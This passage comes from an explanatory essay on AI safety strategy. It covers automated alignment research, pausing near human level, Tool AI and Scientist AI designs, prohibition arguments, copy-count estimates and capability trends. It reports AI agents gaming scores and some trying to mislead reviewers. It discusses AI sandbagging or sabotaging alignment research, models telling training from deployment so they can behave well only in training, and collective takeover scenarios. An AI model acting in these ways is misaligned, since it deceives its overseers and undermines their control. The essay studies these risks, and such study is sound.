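(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined the test results with a geometric mean, so an agent could not do well by improving on just one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

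The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on the test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always did well in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 technical AI safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, to propose methods for mitigating seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment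 failures*.

The contest favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted an idea and never got to improve it. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to include some luck. Chen and colleagues say that the result is not a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. They suggest that people build the tests, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

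In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues gave agents human ideas to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems the agents did not seem to need an expert to choose their direction. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The methods may have made models worse at following instructions, which the headline result doesn't show. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but ten in the same direction look more like a real effect.

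Another trial was closer to what a halt would require. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In around 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 trained the model against the same audits that measured the result.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer. None produced a method that the study reported.

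The authors warn that they tested only failures that others already knew how to measure, and that these measures only approximate how a model behaves in use. They did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Their agents also could not work on a failure that nobody has a test for. Failures that appear only after days of work would take much longer to study, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

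These warnings matter in practice because, when Anthropic investigated its models' hacking incidents, it found that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment that severe.

### Research that nobody can score

Someone must eventually decide whether the next system is safe to build or use. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems doing research could lead people to the wrong decision even if the systems aren't secretly pursuing a goal of their own ("scheming").

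Researchers can't safely test a dangerous superintelligence by releasing it, so they have to study weaker models and artificial situations, then judge what the results imply. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. If they train AI on their approval, it will learn to produce research that looks right to them, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

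The combined evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies find that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly pass it is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on one assumption, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes every study pass the system, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI have the same training and are likely to make the same assumptions. A longer halt would let them write thousands more studies without making the evidence much more independent.

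Carlsmith replies that alignment research varies a lot in how hard it is to check. In much of it, as in ordinary science, people can test predictions with experiments. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, which people can do little to check except think hard. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to find out which ways of checking AI's work are reliable. Companies also have good commercial reasons to solve this problem, since they want AI to do many other jobs that are hard to check.

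A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Developers can measure its progress by objective results such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. For alignment, they have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

The August experiment supports Carlsmith's view of the easier kind of research, but it provides little evidence about the conceptual kind. The difficulty of checking is also a better objection to ending a halt than to starting one. If people can't tell whether human-level AI has solved alignment, they are even less likely to be able to tell with a system smarter than they are.

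### A large workforce with uneven skills

The 52,000 researchers in Leike's example make the plan attractive, but they could also be dangerous, because systems that are each at human level may be collectively superhuman, as in Cotra's story of Magma. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that any AI workforce able to transform safety research could also take over. He also worries that power-seeking AI would sabotage alignment research while working honestly on everything else, or pretend to be worse at alignment research than it is.

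Making each system behave well might not be enough. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

What a workforce of AI systems can do depends on its access as well as its size. Fifty thousand systems that run experiments on small models are less dangerous than fifty thousand with access to banks, weapons factories and the training of their successors. A developer could limit both the number of copies and the work they do, but each limit would also slow the research that the halt was meant to allow. How much this matters depends partly on how many copies the available computers can run.

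Stopping near human level is also difficult because AI does not reach that level in every skill at once. AI has recently improved more in mathematics and programming than in writing or philosophy. If developers stop when the first important skill reaches human level, they may get an excellent programmer that is poor at conceptual research. If they wait for the last skill, the system may by then be far better than people at programming, including hacking and AI research. Carlsmith lists this among his practical worries, since AI might be able to automate capabilities research long before it can automate safety research.

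Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot avoids some of this problem because it doesn't require a system to match people at any particular skill. Developers would ask how much a system could contribute to safety and what it could do against people. A system might pass both tests while being superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at philosophy, so "human level" is only a rough name for the stopping point. But a rule based on two disputable judgements is harder to agree on than a ban on training anything stronger than today's models.

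### Stopping now instead

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, favours a pause but thinks that waiting until AI reaches human level would make a pause harder to achieve. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would be extremely valuable, and the industry would lobby hard to keep improving it.

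Using near-human systems would also make a pause harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and is probably better at that because capability progress is easier to measure. If one person using AI can do what once took a team of PhDs, secret research becomes harder to detect.

Dickens doubts that a company would use its lead for safety when the time came. Pausing would mean a sure loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, or that a rival might cause anyway. The company would be under great pressure to convince itself that continuing was safe. By then, AI might also have changed society so much that earlier plans no longer made sense.

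One important argument he gives on the other side is that the public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to overcome the industry's opposition.

Dickens wrote his essay to add to Katja Grace's short case for pausing as soon as possible. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had argued for slowing down since at least 2022. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complained that people treat the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to give up, but treat the enormous difficulty of alignment as a reason to try harder. It wasn't obvious to her that slowing down was harder than designing safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else built dangerous ones.

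Some people objected that officials know too little about AI to regulate it. Matuschak, in notes also titled *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarises Grace's answer that officials can obstruct something without understanding it well. This answer works better for a pause now than for one at human level, because officials can stop all further training without knowing exactly how capable a model is. To stop at human level, they would have to recognise when a model had reached it.

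Dickens and Grace make a good case that an early pause would be easier. Carlsmith's best reply is that a later one would achieve more, because AI could do far more of the research. The August experiment weakens this reply somewhat. Today's models can already do some alignment research, so people would have AI help during a pause now, though mainly on problems the AI can measure. Dickens also observes that governments may take so long to agree on a pause that AI will reach human level first.

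### What would show that a halt buys safety

A good test would build on OpenAI's 2023 plan to train misaligned models on purpose. One team would prepare a large set of models and give some hidden flaws. AI researchers would study the models without knowing which were flawed, and estimate the chance that each was safe. The first team could then compare the estimates with its record of which models were flawed.

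Suppose the AI researchers give each of 100 models a 95% chance of being safe. If their estimates are accurate, about five models will have flaws. If 20 do, the researchers are badly overconfident. They then spend a six-month halt improving their methods, without becoming more capable themselves, and examine a new set of models. If they now find most of the flaws and their estimates match the results, the halt was worthwhile. If they raise their estimates to 99% and still miss as many flaws, the halt has made people more confident but no safer.

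The methods would also have to work on models more capable than the researchers, since the halt is meant to prepare for them. Outsiders would need a way to verify that nobody had trained a stronger system in the meantime. Even then, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Success would therefore be good evidence for taking a small step beyond human level, but much weaker evidence for going to superintelligence.

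## The view that general superhuman AI should not be built

Most supporters of a halt near human level would use the time to prepare for more capable AI. Others want governments to prohibit AI that is both general and superhuman until scientists agree that it is safe. In the meantime, they would build other kinds of AI, which they claim are safer and can give people most of what they want from AI.

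The case for banning superintelligence and the case for building safer systems depend on each other. A ban would do far more harm if only superintelligence could cure cancer. Without a ban, companies might abandon the safer systems as soon as dangerous ones made more money.

### Three properties that Aguirre would keep apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building any AI system that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at intellectual tasks), each at or above the level of the best people, because the combination lets AI replace people outright. He defines AGI by these three properties because calling it "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

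He would still build what he calls "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. The chapter *Engineering the future* in Keep The Future Human gives several examples.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | Yes | No | No | Among the least problematic |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Among the least problematic |
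| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Among the least problematic |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Very useful, but takes great effort to manage |
| AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden for now |

Tools can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He wants people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, he thinks its makers should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always shut the system down, but researchers can currently prove such things only for short programs and simple properties.

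To enforce this, governments would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection.

He admits that cures would come more slowly, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone will still enjoy AGI's benefits if people wait until it is safe, and that rushing could lose them everything. This is true of humanity as a whole, but less so of people alive today, some of whom would die before the cures arrived.

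In March 2025, Aguirre thought AI was lagging in autonomy, so governments could set limits before any system reached them. But the agents of 2026 act on their own across many fields, and a law based on his three properties might now have to restrict products that companies already sell.

### Many services instead of one system

Cotra credited the point about connecting specialised models to Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy of them. In his "Comprehensive AI Services", AI becomes superhuman at every task people want done, including AI research, but no single system does everything. Each service receives a bounded task, with limited time and resources, and delivers a result.

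For example, a company that wanted a new drug could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous, and another to design a trial. None of these services would have the drug's success as a goal. AI research could work the same way, so progress could be very fast without any system improving itself. Drexler's report is both a forecast and a proposal. He thinks industry naturally develops AI as services, and that nobody needs a single all-purpose agent to get the benefits.

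This design does without an AI that manages the whole project. People can connect the services, but only slowly. If a program connects them and works for months to make the drug a success, the combined system is an agent, even if the separate services are not. Aguirre allows combined systems only if people can monitor and strictly control the whole system, so in practice he would have to regulate the connecting program more closely than the services.

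Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman announced in November 2025, is closer to a set of narrow systems. Suleyman wants AI that far exceeds people in particular fields but stays within limits and isn't highly autonomous. His main example was a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Under this plan, Microsoft would not build unbounded, autonomous superintelligence, but the plan is only a statement of intent, and Suleyman did not call for a ban on anyone else building it.

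### A predictor that stays within human ability

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from a language model that only predicts. A user can "condition" it by supplying an observation and asking what else would be observed. For example, the user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper that appears a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher would have done, so the user gets a year's research without waiting a year.

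The danger is that the model may predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would. When GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and had to name the author, it answered "an AI writer". If the model infers that a malign AI wrote the paper, the most accurate prediction is whatever that AI would write, including any attempt to mislead the reader.

More ambitious requests make a model more likely to predict a paper written by an AI. Suppose AI writes 1% of all papers, and its papers are good as often as people's are. A model predicting a good paper will then give a 1% chance that an AI wrote it. But if an AI's papers are a thousand times more likely than a person's to contain a complete solution to alignment, asking for that solution raises the chance to about 91%.

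Hubinger and colleagues would therefore ask a model only for work that some person or group could conceivably do and that the model itself can do. Developers could write a list of increasingly demanding requests, measure the answers, and stop when the answers no longer improve. This gives up every discovery beyond human reach. Even careful conditioning eventually fails as models improve, so the method can reduce the danger from AI only if work at roughly the level of the best people is enough to make a difference.

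Predictions can also change the events they are about. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, investors sell and prices fall. A model that looks for predictions likely to come true might learn to choose ones that make the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues note that this would be bad for people, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. The researchers are generally pessimistic about this, because other AI systems may anticipate the prediction and act on it anyway. They see more hope in asking about worlds with no powerful AI.

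### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a much more capable predictor. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he blames the incidents of 2026 on the usual combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. He thinks imitation alone is a problem because human text carries the goals of the people who wrote it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas the model that Hubinger and colleagues describe predicts what text people would see.

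Suppose a thousand websites claim that some herb cures cancer. Given the start of another such page, an ordinary language model will probably repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would treat the pages as evidence that people made the claim, and the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why they made it. It might find that advertising explains the pages better.

Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to help scientists, to check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually to help people build superintelligence more safely, so they do not oppose superintelligence in all circumstances. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of the checking role, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Scientist AI estimates the benefits and harms before the agent acts. The paper adds that such a system needs independent checks and operational controls.

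A Scientist AI is designed without the ability to act, so it can suggest an experiment but someone else has to run it. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, says agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that it wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

### LawZero's theorem

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Its main result so far is mathematical and appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

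They require training to ignore the effects of the predictor's answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. For example, training may reward a predictor for explaining past records of bridge collapses, but it may not favour one version because its warning led someone to repair a bridge. Rewarding a system for causing good outcomes would teach it to steer the world.

Before each answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much giving the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would still raise the risk of that harm too much with the guardrail in place. For the kinds of harm considered, a dangerous predictor would usually have to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way.

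The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training multiplies that share. Then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

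The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which fails badly only if it wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

They stress that this is only an illustration. But the mistakes could easily have a common cause. If one predictor in a thousand underestimates the harm of flattery, that predictor might make all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be about one in a thousand. Good training should remove such a bias because the bias makes predictions less accurate, but then the system is safe because it is accurate, not because dangerous predictors are extremely rare.

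Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Experiments that found many dangerous predictors in one band could show that R is too large, but experiments alone could not prove that it is small. The step that turns ordinary text into labelled claims exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse. This case is a good reason to build and test a Scientist AI, but it is not yet evidence that a working one would be safe.

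LawZero has also run an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence had been affected. The models could tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers use one kind in training and sometimes use the other when running a finished model, so models might be able to tell whether they are in training. A model could use this ability to behave well only during training, which gives LawZero another reason to want a system with no motive to do so.

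### Why tools tend to become agents

The main objection to these designs predates them all. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people who build tools will keep turning them into agents, because agents are more profitable and learn more.

Agents are more profitable because they don't have to wait for people. A tool that recommends share trades needs someone to approve each one, while an agent can trade in a fraction of a second. Competition therefore pushes companies to drop human approval, as in thezvi's argument about handing over control.

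Agents learn more because choosing what to learn is a kind of action. A system can improve by deciding which data to collect, which experiment to run, how long to think about a question, or when to consult a database. A system that only receives what people give it cannot make these choices. So even a laboratory that has no competitors and wants only accurate answers has a reason to make its AI more like an agent.

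Gwern's prediction has held up well. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents by 2025. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience is close to Gwern's second point. Holden Karnofsky has hopes for what he calls "limited AI", meaning ways to get useful work from AI while restricting its capabilities. But in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a fictional scenario on his blog Cold Takes, this research remains niche and progresses more slowly than work on making AI more powerful.

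Even a perfect predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that drafts a thousand emails and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to double a company's profits. The program sends the email with the highest estimate, records what happens, and starts again. The combined system pursues profit, and it becomes more capable as the predictor improves. It will send a dishonest email if the predictor correctly rates that email as the most likely to work.

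### The defenders' answers

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their guarantees do not rule out someone using their predictor this way. They propose putting any agency in a separate program, where people can read the goals and rules, and having the predictor check each action for harm. In an ordinary agent, by contrast, training may leave goals inside the neural network that nobody chose or can see.

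People who hold this view also dispute the claim that agents learn more than predictors, because a predictor's own probabilities can be used to choose experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. If both predict a 50% chance of a positive result on a blood test, the test cannot help decide between them. If one theory predicts a 90% chance of a positive result on a different test and the other predicts 10%, a single result makes one theory nine times as likely as the other. A short program can compare the tests and pick the second, so nobody has to train a system to seek knowledge. It may be much harder, though, to write simple rules for how to think about a difficult problem than for how to choose an experiment.

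The guardrail has gaps too. It checks each answer separately, and many small risks can add up. If it allows any answer that multiplies the odds of a disaster by up to 1.01, a thousand such answers could multiply the odds by about 20,000. That would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget. Their analysis also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true of a system flying an aircraft.

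LawZero is now working on versions of Scientist AI that can act, so even an organisation that exists to avoid dangerous agents evidently finds it hard to do without agency.

Drexler answers that most customers have little need for an agent with open-ended goals, because they want a particular result by a certain date and for a certain price, and bounded agents can provide that. This is plausible for translating a book or designing a bridge, but less so for running a company, which has no natural end.

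Aguirre's better answer to the argument from profit is to change the law. If developers had to pay for all the harm done by autonomous, general and highly capable systems, tools might be more profitable than those systems. Gwern's argument then supports prohibition, since it explains why safer designs would not outcompete riskier ones on their own. But it also shows how hard the prohibition would be to enforce, because a few lines of code might turn a legal predictor into an illegal agent. A cap on computing power would help by limiting how capable the predictor could be.

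### The case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training does not let developers choose what an AI ends up wanting. Evolution favored people who found energy-rich food, yet people came to enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence might similarly want something only loosely related to its training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that keeping humans alive would probably not be the best way for it to get what it wanted, and that humans would lose any conflict with it.

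Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban rather than more careful development because they think people get only one try at making superintelligence safe. Engineers made rockets reliable by studying the ones that exploded. AI researchers can practise on weak systems, but at some point they must trust their methods on a system that could kill everyone, and if the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, so Yudkowsky and Soares would stop well short of it. They want the ban to be worldwide because they think a superintelligence built in one country would kill people in all of them, and their institute has drafted a treaty for such a ban.

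The weakest part of this argument is the sharp line it draws between systems whose failures people would survive and systems whose failures would kill everyone. If AI gains dangerous abilities gradually, developers may have serious accidents that people survive, and learn from them as they did from the hacking incidents of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that fixing the failures of weaker systems can teach stronger ones to hide theirs, as happens with Cotra's Alex. That danger is real, but it is far from enough to show that everyone would die.

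People can support a ban without being so certain. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should take great care when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Aguirre argues that even if researchers solved alignment, the companies or governments that controlled such AI could take power from almost everyone else, and a rival country might go to war to stop them.

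People can therefore support a ban without agreeing on why. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

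These conditions are much stricter than the limits that OpenAI and Amodei propose. Even a company that had convinced a regulator that its safeguards were good enough would still need the agreement of scientists with no stake in the project. The requirement for public support comes close to the consent that Häggström found missing from Bostrom's calculation. But the Statement does not explain how to measure either condition or who would decide that both had been met.

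The Statement also forbids less than Aguirre would. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so its ban would allow a general, autonomous system that only matched the best people, which Aguirre would forbid. If the definition compares each system with each person, the ban would also allow the collectively superhuman workforce that takes over in Cotra's story.

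## How far beyond people training can go

The racing-forward assumption requires AI to be collectively superhuman, which is a different test from the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. A single system that outperformed each living scientist might still be less capable than eight billion people combined.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three forms that an intellect far above the human one could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any mind or organisation today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

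AI systems could become collectively superhuman through any mixture of number, speed and quality, but these are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose a research project would take one person 100 days, 10 of them spent on steps that each depend on the one before. A million copies of an AI that works at the same speed could split the other 90 days' work, but they would still need a little over 10 days. If every copy also thinks ten times as fast, the 10 days shrink to one, unless the steps include something that faster thinking can't speed up, such as growing cells in a dish. And if the project needs an idea that no copy could have, neither more copies nor faster ones will finish it.

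### How many copies a training run pays for

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run many copies. Karnofsky used this reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to estimate that the chips that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

The number comes from a single division:

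copies = training computation / computation one copy uses in a year

Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. If a training run takes 10^30 FLOP and a copy uses 10^14 FLOP a second, the computation used for training could run one copy for about 300 million years, which is similar to Karnofsky's number.

Inputs based on today's models would be smaller. A model with 10^11 active parameters (the adjustable values it uses at each step) performs about two operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. At 50 tokens a second, one copy uses about 10^13 FLOP a second.

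| | Inputs that give Karnofsky's number | A large recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One copy, per second | 10^14 FLOP | 10^13 FLOP |
| One copy, per year | 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Copies for a year | About 300 million | About 1.6 million |

The recent model gives 200 times fewer copies because its training run is 2,000 times smaller, while each copy needs only 10 times less computation to run. The number of copies of a human-level AI therefore depends on how much more computation developers use to train it than to run each copy, and companies do not publish these inputs for their best models. If the recent model had ten times as many active parameters, there would be only 160,000 copies.

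The smaller estimate is consistent with the millions of copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train such a model would be enough to run that many copies. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected hundreds of millions of copies, enough to fit a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year.

Instead of running as many copies of a system as its chips allow, a company could run a tenth as many at ten times the speed. It could also use some of the computation to train a larger system, as Carl Shulman pointed out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, and so run fewer copies of a better one.

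Because 1.6 million copies can run around the clock, they put in as many hours as about 7 million full-time workers. The world has around 9 million full-time researchers, so if each copy were as good as a competent scientist, one company could nearly double the world's research labour. But 7 million is less than 0.1% of humanity. A speed of 50 tokens a second is roughly fifteen times as fast as speech. Even if each copy therefore thinks fifteen times as fast as a person, the total is equivalent to only about 100 million workers.

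Defeating humanity takes more than labour. The copies run in data centres that people power and can switch off. Since they are identical, a trick that fools one may fool them all. They would have to share an aim, coordinate without anyone noticing, and get hold of money, machines or weapons. The calculation does show that a developer could very quickly have more AI workers than it can supervise. For a takeover to follow, Cotra's argument also depends on people giving those workers access to a good part of the economy, or on the workers being much cleverer than people.

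### The case that people are not far below the ceiling

Many researchers doubt that training will produce anything much cleverer than people in the ways that matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. One reason they give is that much knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days, but hospitals can't test treatments on patients anywhere near that fast. Where mistakes could do serious harm, as with self-driving cars, developers have to gather experience slowly.

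Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and AI about to climb past. People owe their power to tools and institutions as well as their brains, and better AI gives them better tools. In some tasks, AI may have little room to improve on people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If, for example, chance limits the best possible forecaster to being right 75% of the time, and a good team is already right 72% of the time, a superintelligence could beat the team by only three percentage points.

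Diminishing returns are another reason for doubt. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls very slowly as developers use more computation. On the trend they found, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation.

Other sceptics doubt only today's methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images, argues that systems trained on text lack a working model of the physical world and that human-level AI will need a different design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. If they are right, today's methods will stall, but somebody might still find methods that don't.

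The computer scientist Cal Newport is the bluntest skeptic. When several Anthropic employees said in September 2026 that AI might kill billions of people within a few years, he replied that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* adds that scaling up language models alone won't be nearly enough. Companies answer that their models will work out the missing steps themselves. Newport regards this as an old science-fiction idea that lets people discuss frightening scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

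He is right to complain that the details are missing, but nobody needs to know in advance how a superintelligence will work in order to train one, just as DeepMind didn't need to know what strategy AlphaGo Zero would use. The useful question is whether companies' current methods are reaching their limits.

### Scores, and tests that are too short

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's figure of 14 or 15 for the period since 2024. Released models have improved steadily, with no sign of levelling off or sudden acceleration. The index can't show whether intelligence has a single scale, because Epoch built the index's scale from the tests people happened to write.

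METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon for that model of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later update, calculates that the horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year. The post also describes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

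That forecast is hard to check because the best models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for the Mythos model, based on its other scores, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and considers longer measurements unreliable. METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

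*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that the tasks come mostly from software engineering and simple reasoning, where language models are especially good. METR has since compared nine other benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement. This answers only half of the objection, because models can improve just as fast at other skills while starting from a much lower level. If a model's time horizon is a hundred times shorter in robotics than in programming, and both horizons double every seven months, robotics trails programming by nearly four years.

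ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Marcus says is missing. It puts a system into small, unfamiliar games and leaves it to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. With a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9%.

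Only the higher score supports a reader's comment on Newport's essay that AI had now completely solved the test. The lower score is the fair comparison with other companies' models, but the higher one is arguably the better guide to what OpenAI can do with its own systems, because the company can use any harness it likes. By either score, Marcus's claim about unfamiliar problems looks much weaker than it did in March.

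### Two proofs

AI has now done things in mathematics that no person had managed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point at which the equations stop giving sensible values. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours.

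That amounts to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full-time. Mathematicians have almost certainly spent longer than that on the problem, so the number of agents can't be the whole explanation. The agents may have had better ideas, or combined their ideas faster than people in separate universities do.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published result, which concerns a smooth fluid initially at rest, is narrower than the first announcement suggested. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over credit that involves unpublished research by outside mathematicians. There is therefore more doubt about how much of the idea came from the agents than about whether the proof is correct. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a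 computer can check every step, so others can verify the mathematics without relying on the company.

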